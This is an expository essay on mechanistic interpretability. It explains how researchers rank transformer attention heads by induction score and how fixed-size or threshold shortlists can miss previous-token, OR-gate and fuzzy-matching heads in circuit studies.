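# Selecting attention heads by induction score, and the distributed circuits this can miss

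## Attention heads, circuits and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study, part by part, of how a trained neural network computes its output. In language models, much of this work concerns attention heads, the units that carry information from one place in a text to another. Even a small model has more than a hundred heads, so researchers often score every head for one simple behaviour and study only the few that score highest. They usually choose induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and attending to whatever followed it. This lets a model continue a passage it has already seen once.

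GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) gave it 32 prompts, each a sequence of 128 random tokens (words or pieces of words) followed by an exact copy. For every head, Wang measured the average attention during the copy to the token that had followed the current token in the original sequence. The five heads with the highest averages were L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10, where L5H1 means head 1 of layer 5. A researcher who studies only these five may miss others among the remaining 139 that do part of the copying in a way that can't be seen from any single head.

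### The residual stream and the two parts of a head

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that keeps a running vector at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. In GPT-2 small it has 768 dimensions. It starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Each layer then contributes its attention heads and an MLP, a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Every component reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream at position $i$ is therefore a plain sum:

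$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ wrote at that position, and the sum runs over all earlier components. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and their outputs add, so a researcher can remove one head's term without changing the others in that layer. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 4 can pass information to a head in layer 7 without any component in between taking part.

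A head's own work splits into two parts. Leaving out a constant scale, its attention pattern and its output are

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad h(x)_i = W_{OV} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j$$

The QK part (for query and key) determines where the head attends. It compares a query from the current position $i$ with a key from each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. The OV part (for output and value) determines what the head takes from those positions and what it writes. The two parts are separate matrices, so two heads with identical attention patterns can write entirely different things. Because the weights must sum to one even when nothing matches, attention to a position doesn't always serve a purpose. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token in that case and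 do nothing.

### Induction in two stages

Take a text of the form "A B … A", where A and B can be any tokens. Induction predicts B. At the second A, the model has to find B, and B looks nothing like A. A head that compared the current token with the content of earlier tokens would land on the first A, one place too early. The solution needs two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from every position to the one just before it. At B it reads A, and it adds to B's residual stream a record that A came before.
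2. An induction head, in a later layer, forms its query at the second A from the token A. Its keys come from the records that the previous-token head left, so the best match is the position whose record is "A came before", and that position is B. The head attends there, and its OV part raises the model's score for B as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token head is L4H11. Using only the weights, Wang compared the directions that heads write to with the directions that later heads read from, and found that L4H11 was the strongest key-side writer into all five of the induction heads above. L4H11 attends one position back, so it is not one of the five itself. Anyone who looks only at an induction head's attention pattern will see where it attends but miss the head that makes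 it attend there. Elhage and colleagues warned of this when they first described the mechanism.

An induction circuit needs at least two heads, and real models often use more. Some induction heads match on several preceding tokens. A bug distorted one of the diagrams in the 2021 paper. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads in that small model also rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

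The mechanism needs at least two layers. All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so an induction head cannot use what another head in the same layer writes. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of this limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They showed that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can solve the task on sequences of length $n$ only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant embedding dimension are enough, and only the precision has to grow, as $\log n$.

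The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice holds $k$ bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must learn the bit at that index from one message sent by Alice. They build a sequence by interleaving Alice's bits with Bob's markers, with a question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the end. Induction at the last position then outputs that bit. In a one-layer model, Alice's bits reach the last position only through one weighted average and one normalising sum per head, which she can send in roughly $hmp$ bits. Any scheme requires her to send at least $k$ bits, so a one-layer model can perform induction on these sequences only if $hmp$ is at least roughly $k$.

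The theorem covers ordinary transformers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture so that each key could mix the current token's key with the previous token's. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning that they otherwise lack. This fits the two-stage account well, because the change gives keys the previous-token information that a previous-token head normally provides.

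The 2021 work studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The 2022 paper extended the idea to larger models and defined an induction head as one that does both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. In copying, it raises the logit of the token it attends to. The induction score measures prefix matching.

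Olsson and colleagues also linked induction heads to in-context learning, by which they meant that a model predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones (learning a task from a few worked examples is a narrower notion). They measured this as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, the gap rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short period of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when induction heads also formed. Removing these heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the in-context learning. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models, where they described the evidence that induction heads explain in-context learning as mainly correlational.

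### Ablation

Removing a head means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the current prompt, and researchers disagree about what the replacement should be. If a head writes 10 along some direction on half of all prompts and 12 on the other half, only the difference between the two values carries information about the prompt.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with 0, which removes the signal but also shifts the residual stream by about 11. If later components depend on the amount the head normally adds, some of the damage comes from this shift. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results on GPT-2 small, and Wang warns that it can make heads look more important than they are.

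Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which here is 11. This removes the variation in the output but keeps the constant part. The choice of reference set matters because any information shared by all its prompts is kept. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name appears twice. Averaging over those sentences would have kept the information that a name repeats, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

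Resample ablation replaces an output with its value from a run on another input, here 10 or 12. Each replacement is therefore a value the model really produces, but a combination of several may still be unusual.

### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher thinks produce some behaviour. The usual formalization comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and proposed a circuit of 26 heads. To run a circuit $C$ by itself, they ablated every head in the model $M$ that was not in $C$. Let $F$ be the average performance on the task, measured here by how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one.

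A circuit $C$ is faithful if it alone performs like the full model $M$, meaning that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The full model had a margin of 3.56 and the circuit fell short of it by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the machinery. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, running side by side, either of which is enough for the task. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, and an account that stopped at $C_1$ would be wrong about the model. Completeness is the requirement that rules this out. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ should do the same to the circuit as to the whole model:

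$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{ should be small}$$

If $C = C_1$ and $K$ is all of $C_1$, removing $K$ leaves the circuit empty and it fails, while the model can still use $C_2$, so the difference is large. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, which makes checking them all infeasible. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a test from earlier work that needs only one ablation. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the behaviour collapses. In the example it does not, because $C_2$ remains. However, this test can miss a fault that appears only when part of the circuit is removed.

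Someone who shortlists five induction heads makes a claim about a circuit, in this sense, only if they also say that the five heads account for the model's copying. Both tests then apply to that claim.

### Noising and denoising

Ablation tests a head by disrupting it in a run where the model shows the behaviour. Restoring the head in a run where the behaviour is absent can lead to a different conclusion about it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference. Both experiments use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not.

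Noising, also called resample ablation, runs the model on the clean prompt and pastes in one component's output from the corrupted run. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary. Denoising does the reverse, pasting one component's clean output into a run on the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour returns, that output was sufficient to restore it.

In the idealised two-head circuit, suppose the clean prompt is "A B … A" and the corrupted prompt is "X B … A". Noising the previous-token head at B replaces the record "A came before" with "X came before", so the induction head can't match the final A to that record and doesn't copy B. Noising the induction head also stops the copying, so both heads are necessary. Denoising either head restores the prediction of B.

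Suppose the corrupted prompt is instead "X B … Y", with the final token changed too. Restoring the record at B no longer helps, because the query comes from Y and finds no match. Restoring the induction head's output still works, since the saved output already contains the result of everything upstream. The head that writes the record at B was sufficient with the earlier prompt but is insufficient with this one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts the researcher chose.

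They also describe what happens when two components A and B (heads now, not tokens) feed a third and the researcher patches only one of them:

| How A and B combine | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | Behaviour breaks | No effect |
| Either enough (OR) | No effect | Behaviour returns |

Two induction heads form an OR gate if each can copy B without the other. If a researcher noises either one alone, the other still copies B, so the output hardly changes and the noised head looks unimportant. Only noising both at once stops the copying. According to Chen and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, which cannot recover all the members of an OR gate.

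## The induction score and what it leaves out

To score heads for induction, researchers use a test like Wang's, in which a model reads $N$ random tokens and then an exact copy. Every token in the copy has occurred once before, $N$ places back, so the token that came after it is $N-1$ places back. The induction score is the average attention a head pays to that position. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, take this average over every token of the copy except the last:

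$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

Here $A_{N+k,\,k+1}$ is the attention weight from the $k$-th token of the copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. In the text A B C A B C, $N = 3$. The token at position 4 is A, and the first A was followed by B at position 2. The token at position 5 is B, and the first B was followed by C at position 3. If a head's attention weight is 0.9 from position 4 to position 2 and 0.7 from position 5 to position 3, its score is $(0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8$.

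A head that always attends to the target scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the positions available to it would score 0.225 on this tiny example, but only about 0.0007 with the 1,000 tokens that Bajaj and colleagues used. This lower baseline is one reason to use long sequences.

Sources differ slightly on which positions they include in the sum. Position 6 also has a target, since the first C was followed by A at position 4. Bajaj and colleagues leave this position out, while *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) includes it and divides by $N$. The demonstration code for TransformerLens, a widely used library for inspecting language models, averages one more entry, the attention from the last token of the first copy to the first token. Nothing has repeated at that point, but induction heads often attend to the first token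 when they find no match, so this entry can raise their scores. With 50 tokens the increase is at most 0.02, which matters only when two heads have nearly equal scores.

### Versions of the score

Larger differences come from the choice of text. The original induction score is the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses the TransformerLens framework. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compares a head's attention with uniform attention. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool from Anthropic for examining attention heads, scores heads on ordinary text.

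| Version | Text | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | A start token, then 25 random tokens in four copies | Average attention to the targets in earlier copies |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 random tokens in two copies, 1,000 samples | Average attention to the target, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Xu | 256 tokens of the form "filler, A B, filler, A", 2,000 samples | Attention from the last A to B, divided by uniform attention |
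| Luger and colleagues | A standard text dataset | Average attention over all pairs where literal induction applies |

The original definition is worded backwards at one point. It describes the head as attending to tokens that "were followed by" the current token, which would be two places too early. The definition's next sentence describes the target correctly.

In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Jordan" after "Michael" because the two words go together, whether or not the pair has already occurred. Olsson and colleagues used sequences of random tokens to rule this out. Luger and colleagues give up this safeguard to measure heads on the kind of text the model normally processes. Random sequences also work on models whose embeddings have no learned meaning yet. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses them for that reason, with 16 sequences of 128 tokens, on models that combine old attention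 layers with fresh embeddings.

Gemma also handles uniformly random tokens badly, so *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for the Penzai library, uses 20 random digits followed by a copy of them. But there are only ten digits, so some recur within the first 20, and a head that matches on a single digit may then attend to several positions. Most of the candidate heads attended to the target only after one or two digits of the copy. Both effects lower the average score, but neither means that a head is bad at induction. Olsson and colleagues also warn that without a start token, some heads that do prefix matching on real data get anomalously low scores.

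Xu's ratio is meant to make scores comparable across sequence lengths. For a sequence of $T$ tokens with $k$ target positions, it is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

With 256 tokens and one target, a selectivity of 50 corresponds to an attention weight of about 0.2, and the ratio cannot exceed 255. But Xu reports previous-token heads with ratios in the millions, so the code may use a different baseline from the printed formula. For each model, Xu also computes the same ratio for 500 randomly drawn target positions. This noise floor is a more useful addition because it shows how large a value can arise by chance.

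Raw scores are hard to interpret without this kind of reference point. Bajaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.54 for Mistral 7B, with standard deviations of only 0.05 and 0.06. *What Survives the Reset* calls a head an induction head if it scores above 0.3, so the average head in either model would qualify. Yin and Steinhardt, however, describe a long tail of heads with low scores in the models they studied. Averages as high as Bajaj and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with the idea that induction is a specialised job, and 0.3 would be a poor threshold to reuse across implementations of the score.

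### What the head writes

The induction score measures only a head's attention pattern, not the effect of its OV circuit. A head can score high by attending to the right token even if it makes the model less likely to predict that token.

L10H7 in GPT-2 small does roughly this. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that when earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, L10H7 attends to that token's earlier position and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", and L10H7 lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On repeated random text, the induction heads in layers 5 to 7 predict the token that came next the first time. The same mechanism should then make L10H7 attend to that token's earlier position, which is the position the induction score counts, so the head's score would rise even though it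 lowers the logit of the token being copied.

Olsson and colleagues therefore defined a separate copying score. They run a head on 25 random tokens and convert its output into logits, skipping all later layers. They subtract the mean, set negative values to zero, and compute what share of the remaining increase goes to the token the head attends to. They rescale the result so that 1 means the head raises only that token's logit and −1 means it raises only those of other tokens. Because the method discards decreases, a head that suppresses the attended token gets the same lowest score as one that raises only unrelated tokens.

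The two scores can rank heads differently. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues compared a head that copies text literally with one that helps translate between English, French and German:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The translation head scores higher on attention but does far less direct copying. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the head's output further, so a low copying score doesn't show that a head does nothing.

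In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion. They needed both scores to rule out that these were ordinary induction heads repeating the user's answer. They scored all 1,024 heads and counted as induction heads only those in the top 5% for both attention and copying. The top 5% on each score contains about 51 heads, but only seven heads were in both groups, and none of the ten main opinion heads was among them. A shortlist of the top 5% by attention would therefore include about 44 heads outside the top 5% for copying, though some of these may still copy to some degree.

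Neither copying score measures how strongly a head writes. Olsson and colleagues' score is a proportion, and Chen, Ying and colleagues deliberately made theirs independent of the size of the head's output. If two heads have the same attention pattern and write in the same direction, but one writes a vector ten times as long, they get identical scores for attention and for copying, even though one changes the logits about ten times as much. To see the difference, a researcher has to look at the raw contribution to the logits or ablate the heads.

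*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends using prefix matching alone by citing an earlier experiment in which researchers pruned heads in ascending order of copying score. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. If nearly every head copies a little, a high copying score does not single out induction heads. This is a good reason not to rank heads by copying score alone, but a weaker reason to skip the copying test for heads that already have the right attention pattern, because prefix matching alone would not exclude L10H7.

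There is also some direct evidence that the output side adds information. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them. A version of this method that used only prefix matching was worse at finding the examples that promote induction than one that used the whole head.

### The heads that make the match possible

A previous-token head such as L4H11 should have an induction score close to zero, because it puts most of its attention on the preceding token and has little left for the token the score measures. At position 4 of A B C A B C, for example, it attends to position 3, but the score counts only attention to position 2.

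Ranking heads by induction score alone leaves out previous-token heads, even though removing them can stop induction heads from matching the current token to its earlier occurrence. Researchers who want to find previous-token heads have to score them separately. Olsson and colleagues average the attention from each token to the one before it, using text from the training data. *What Survives the Reset* does the same on its random sequences, with a cut-off of 0.5.

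A previous-token score would not find every helper either. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has another way to do induction, which they call pointer arithmetic:

1. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies that token's position into the residual stream at the second A.
2. The induction head uses this position in its query, shifts it forward by one, and so attends to B.

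The helper head here attends $N$ places back, but the induction score counts attention $N-1$ places back, so the score misses it. Xu's screen would detect it, because the screen has a separate class for heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token. This mechanism requires a model that adds position information to the residual stream, which GPT-2 does but the models Olsson and colleagues trained for their study did not.

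### Matches that are not exact

A head can only match on identity when the tokens are random, but in real text it can match on many other properties. Luger and colleagues found a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", this head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This is not literal induction, because "gleam" has not occurred before, so an induction score does not count it even when computed on ordinary text.

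To find out why the head attends there, they split its attention into interactions between features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable properties. In literal induction, the strongest interaction is between "the current token is X" and "this token comes after X". Here it was between a feature for a vowel sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The output side worked as in any other induction head, reading a line break and making the model more likely to predict one. The fuzziness was all in the QK part, which determines where the head attends.

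Other heads matched words with their translations or their opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first item of one list with the first item of another. Early layers mostly contained literal copying, and the looser kinds of matching appeared in the middle layers. Luger and colleagues still consider the induction score useful for finding heads, but say it doesn't track fuzzy induction.

A fuzzy head can still score high. The rhyming head also matches exact repeats of "I'm", and the translation head above reached 0.85 on random tokens. Another head in the same 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.94. On lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. The score would have shortlisted this head and the translation head, but it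 wouldn't have shown what they do beyond literal copying. It is less likely to find a head that matches only by meaning, or the concept-copying heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), which attend to the end of the next word instead of its first token.

### Second roles

The induction score is an average over positions, so a head that acts as an induction head at only some positions can get a low score. A score of 0.2 could mean that a head puts a fifth of its attention on the target at every position. It could also mean that the head attends fully to the target at a fifth of the positions and to the first token at all the others.

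Xu found a likely case of this in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. A selectivity cut-off of 50 selected three heads, and ablating them produced 94% of the effect on induction. The rest came from heads with selectivities between 10 and 50. Xu thinks these heads probably both attend to the first token and perform induction. Labelling each head by its strongest pattern would make the problem worse, since at least 70% of the heads in models like this one count as first-token heads. Xu therefore screens every head for induction, whatever else it does.

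Conversely, a head can score high for induction when its main job in a real task is something else. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, gives an example from the GPT-2 small circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". L9H6 and L9H9 copy the right name to the output, while L5H5 and L6H9 work earlier and affect those heads indirectly. All four are in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying, so neither score separates the two jobs.

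The post suggests this may be because some heads do complicated things with the context of natural text and fall back on induction when random tokens offer no other structure to use, while other heads have no such fallback. In the comments, the author describes a test that replaced the distant context in one head's input with unrelated text and measured how much worse the model predicted. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on distant context but had low induction scores. It was unclear what these heads do with that context, and whether it is some form of induction.

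### Two definitions of an induction head

Much of this trouble arises because "induction head" has two definitions. Olsson and colleagues define it by behaviour, as a head that does prefix matching and copying, regardless of how it finds the target. Elhage and colleagues define it by mechanism, as the later head in the two-head circuit. A head that uses pointer arithmetic can fully meet the behavioural definition without using that circuit. The induction score tests half of the behavioural definition and none of the mechanistic one.

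*Some common confusion about induction heads* criticises people for conflating the two-head circuit with heads identified by their behaviour. They explain the circuit, then cite evidence that induction heads matter in large models, where researchers had identified the heads by behaviour. A high induction score for a head in layer 28 of a large model doesn't show how that head works.

The simple mechanism is incomplete even in small models. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test on two-layer attention-only models. The team replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this restored. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention restored 99%. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact "A B … A" matches restored about 65%. Allowing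 matches on two preceding tokens added 10 points, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

Still, a head's behaviour does correlate with its mechanism where researchers can check both. Olsson and colleagues built a measure of prefix matching from the weights alone. For each head, they took the part of its QK computation that reads the output of previous-token heads in earlier layers, and tested whether it favours positions where the preceding token equals the current one. In small attention-only models, this measure correlated well with the prefix-matching score. The copying score also correlated with a measure based on the OV weights. Heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, especially at the top of the ranking, which is the part used for a shortlist.

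The alternatives also take much more work. Analysing weights becomes far harder once a model has MLPs. Ablating heads one at a time takes a separate run for each head, and Olsson and colleagues estimate that the total compute grows as the 1.33rd power of the number of parameters. Even in their small models, ablating each head took 10,000 examples at every training checkpoint. The TransformerLens version of the induction score covers every head in GPT-2 small in one pass over ten short sequences, without using the model's predictions, and L5H5 stands out immediately. For a model with a thousand heads, the score is a sensible way to decide which heads to examine first.

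## Cutting the ranking at K

After scoring and ranking every head, the researcher has to decide how many of the top-scoring heads to select. The simplest rule is a fixed number. Wang selects the top five heads in every model, from GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, to Pythia 2.8B, which has 1,024. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) selects 50. Bajaj and colleagues remove between 1 and 300 heads, and their main results are for 100.

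Others take a percentage. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use the top 1% and the top 3%. Yin and Steinhardt use 2%, a figure they borrowed from earlier work on function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To the nearest whole head, these rules select:

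| Rule | Model with 144 heads | Model with 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top five (Wang) | 5 | 5 |
| Top 1% (Crosbie and Shutova) | 1 | 10 |
| Top 2% (Yin and Steinhardt) | 3 | 20 |
| Top 3% (Crosbie and Shutova) | 4 | 31 |
| Top 100 (Bajaj and colleagues) | 100 | 100 |

Selecting a fixed number of heads makes it hard to compare models that have different numbers of heads. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 2026) studied systems that feed speech into an unmodified language model through a small trained adapter. They stopped the ten heads with the highest induction scores from reading the speech. The word error rate rose from about 4% to between 23% and 54% with Gemma as the language model, but only to between 4% and 6% with Ministral. Gemma may depend more on its induction heads, but ten heads are also about 5% of Gemma's total and 1.2%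 of Ministral's. In a later experiment, they selected 3% of each model's heads, or 6 in Gemma and 25 in Ministral.

A percentage has the opposite problem, because the number of induction heads may not grow in proportion to the total number of heads. Xu found 11 strongly induction-selective heads among the 384 in Pythia 410M, but only three among the 256 in OLMo 1B. A 2% rule would select about eight heads in Pythia and five in OLMo, so it would miss three of Pythia's strongly selective heads and include two OLMo heads that aren't strongly selective.

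Some researchers apply the cut within each layer. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, points out that a few layers can dominate a single ranking of all heads, and offers selecting a fixed number per layer as an alternative. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) takes the top 2% of each layer. Per-layer cuts suit induction badly because the first layer can't contain an induction head, but the rule selects from it anyway. A 2% cut is also too small for a 12-head layer, where it comes to about a quarter of a head. Rounding up to one head per layer would select 12 heads in GPT-2 small, or 8% of its heads.

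### Absolute thresholds

Selecting a fixed number or percentage of heads always returns some, even from a model with no induction heads, whereas a threshold on the score can return none. The comparison in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) required such a threshold. One model, with 128 heads, was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained with a loss that excluded tokens induction could predict. In the ordinary model, 12 heads scored above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with only one in the other. Selecting the top 2% would have returned three heads from each model and hidden this difference.

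The weakness of an absolute threshold is that the heads it selects depend on how the researcher computes the score. Crosbie and Shutova report that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B (about 31) score 0.3 or more. In Bajaj and colleagues' measurements of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, the average head scores at least 0.3.

The exact cut matters less if there is a wide gap in the scores. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) scored the heads of GPT-2 small for a different job, detecting whether a token has already occurred. The top four heads attended to repeated tokens between 51 and 146 times as strongly as to a baseline, and the fifth only 2.7 times, so any threshold between 2.7 and 51 gives the same list. (A wide gap doesn't guarantee that the list is right. One of the four turned out to attend to all earlier text, repeated or not.)

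Only some models have a clear gap between the induction scores of the top heads and the rest. In OLMoE 1B-7B, Xu's selectivity measure gives the same four heads at thresholds of 30 and 50. In Pythia 1B, the list grows from three heads at 50 to six at 30 and 11 at 10, with no obvious cutoff.

### Thresholds from a null distribution

Another approach is to base the threshold on chance, as Xu's noise floor does. A head counts as above the floor if its induction selectivity exceeds the 99th percentile of the values for random targets.

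Passing this test is weak grounds for selecting a head. In Pythia 410M, about 71 heads (18.5%) pass it, compared with the 11 that Xu puts in the induction circuit. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) also found too many heads to make a short list. It tested the effect of 1,600 heads on one kind of decision, and 975 had a statistically significant effect, some helping and some hindering, even after subtracting each head's effect at control points and correcting for the number of tests. With enough data, a significance test can detect very small effects, so the researcher still has to decide how large an effect is worth studying.

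The choice of null also matters. *The Anxiety of Influence* reports that none of 10,000 random groups of four heads matched the average score of its top four. A ranking of pure noise would almost certainly pass this test too, because the top four have the highest average of any four heads by construction, and the 10,000 groups are a tiny sample of the about 17 million ways to choose four heads from 144.

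A better test accounts for the researcher having picked the best of many heads. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) scored 784 heads in Qwen-7B on how well they signal that the model is giving in to a user. It then shuffled the labels many times, recorded the best score any head reached on each shuffle, and took the 95th percentile of those best scores, 0.821, as the threshold. The best head passed, scoring 0.840 on the real labels.

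The same head failed a second test, which required it to beat the mean of its own shuffled scores by two standard deviations. That threshold was 0.924, higher than the one that allowed for all 784 heads, because the shuffled scores had heavy tails and a few extreme values inflated the standard deviation. Wang found a related problem when selecting connections between heads. The null distribution came from the observed scores, and strong connections inflated its spread by up to five times. Using the mean and standard deviation instead of estimates based on the median would have removed 61% of the connections.

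### What the shortlist is for

How much a missed head matters depends on what the researcher does with the list. A missed head matters little if the researcher is picking examples to study. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten highest-scoring heads in each of their models one by one. If their ranking had missed an induction head, they would have had one fewer example, and what they learned about the others would still hold.

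A missed head matters more when the list defines a set to ablate. It keeps copying after the listed heads are ablated, so the model seems to depend less on induction heads than it does. It can also end up in the control group. Fedorchenko and Alumäe compared their top ten heads with random heads from the same layers and excluded only the top ten from the random draw, so the control could include the eleventh-ranked head. If that head also does induction, blocking it makes the control runs worse and shrinks the difference between the two conditions. Bajaj and colleagues guard against this by excluding the top 300 heads from their random sets.

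The cost is highest when the shortlist restricts where a circuit search may look. If $S$ is the shortlist and $C$ is the circuit that the search returns, then

$$C \subseteq S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h \notin S \ \Rightarrow \ h \notin C$$

for any head $h$. The search can throw out heads that don't belong, but it never tests a head outside $S$ and so can't bring one back. After an incomplete ablation, someone can at least repeat the experiment with a larger K. A circuit found this way gives no sign of whether a head is absent because the search rejected it or because the search never considered it.

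In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) show that filtering a model's connections can save time, but that a strict filter can remove connections that matter. They filter using a fast estimate of how much ablating each connection would change the output. A slower method then learns which of the remaining connections to keep. On the task of completing "John gave a drink to" in GPT-2 small, the slower method took 2,921 seconds alone and 1,579 seconds after filtering.

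When the fast estimate alone removed about 94% of the connections, it lost some of the S-inhibition heads, which keep later heads from copying the wrong name. These heads work together, and each has a low score individually. Gu and colleagues therefore set a very low threshold for the first cut, and the final circuit kept all four of the S-inhibition heads they were tracking. They haven't yet worked out how low the threshold needs to be. Their filter estimates causal effects, which an induction score does not, so there is even less reason to treat a shortlist based on induction scores as a safe first cut for a task like this.

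### Precision and recall

Two quantities describe the errors a shortlist can make. Let $T$ be the set of heads that really take part in the behaviour:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}$$

Precision is the share of shortlisted heads that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant heads that are shortlisted. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall and may raise it, but it usually lowers precision. A circuit search that starts from the shortlist can improve precision by removing irrelevant heads, but it can't improve recall because it doesn't consider heads outside the shortlist.

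Precision and recall both depend on what counts as $T$. In Pythia 1B, Xu's induction screen selects three heads. A separate screen selects eight previous-token heads, which as a group are also necessary for induction. If $T$ is the set of induction heads, the three-head list may be close to perfect. If $T$ is all 11 heads, the list's precision is still 100%, but its recall is 27%.

Average precision can also grade a whole ranking, without choosing K. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranks all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and compares the ranking with the 26 heads in the known name-completion circuit. It goes down the ranking, records the precision at each of the 26, and averages the results. If the circuit had only two heads, at ranks 1 and 4, the average precision would be $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. A random ranking of the 144 heads would score about 0.18. This method needs a known circuit, which is seldom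 available for a new model.

Xu proposes a selectivity threshold of 2 for recall, when the shortlisted heads will be tested further, and 50 for precision, when the researcher wants to name the members of a circuit. Matching the threshold to the purpose is sound, but the evidence for both numbers is weaker than it looks.

Xu supports the lower threshold, 2, by noting that it keeps every head with a selectivity of 10 or more. A threshold of 2 must do that, so this is not evidence about heads that contribute to induction without showing the pattern. The reported counts also conflict. The threshold is reportedly above every model's noise floor and keeps between 21% and 38% of heads, but only 4.7% of heads in OLMo 1B are above the noise floor.

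The threshold of 50 comes from Pythia 410M, where ablating every head above it reduced accuracy on the induction task to zero. This is good evidence that the list contains enough heads to stop induction, but not that the list is precise, since accuracy would also fall to zero if half the heads on it were irrelevant. In OLMo 1B, the same threshold selects three heads, although removing just two of them does as much damage as removing all three.

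### One label per head

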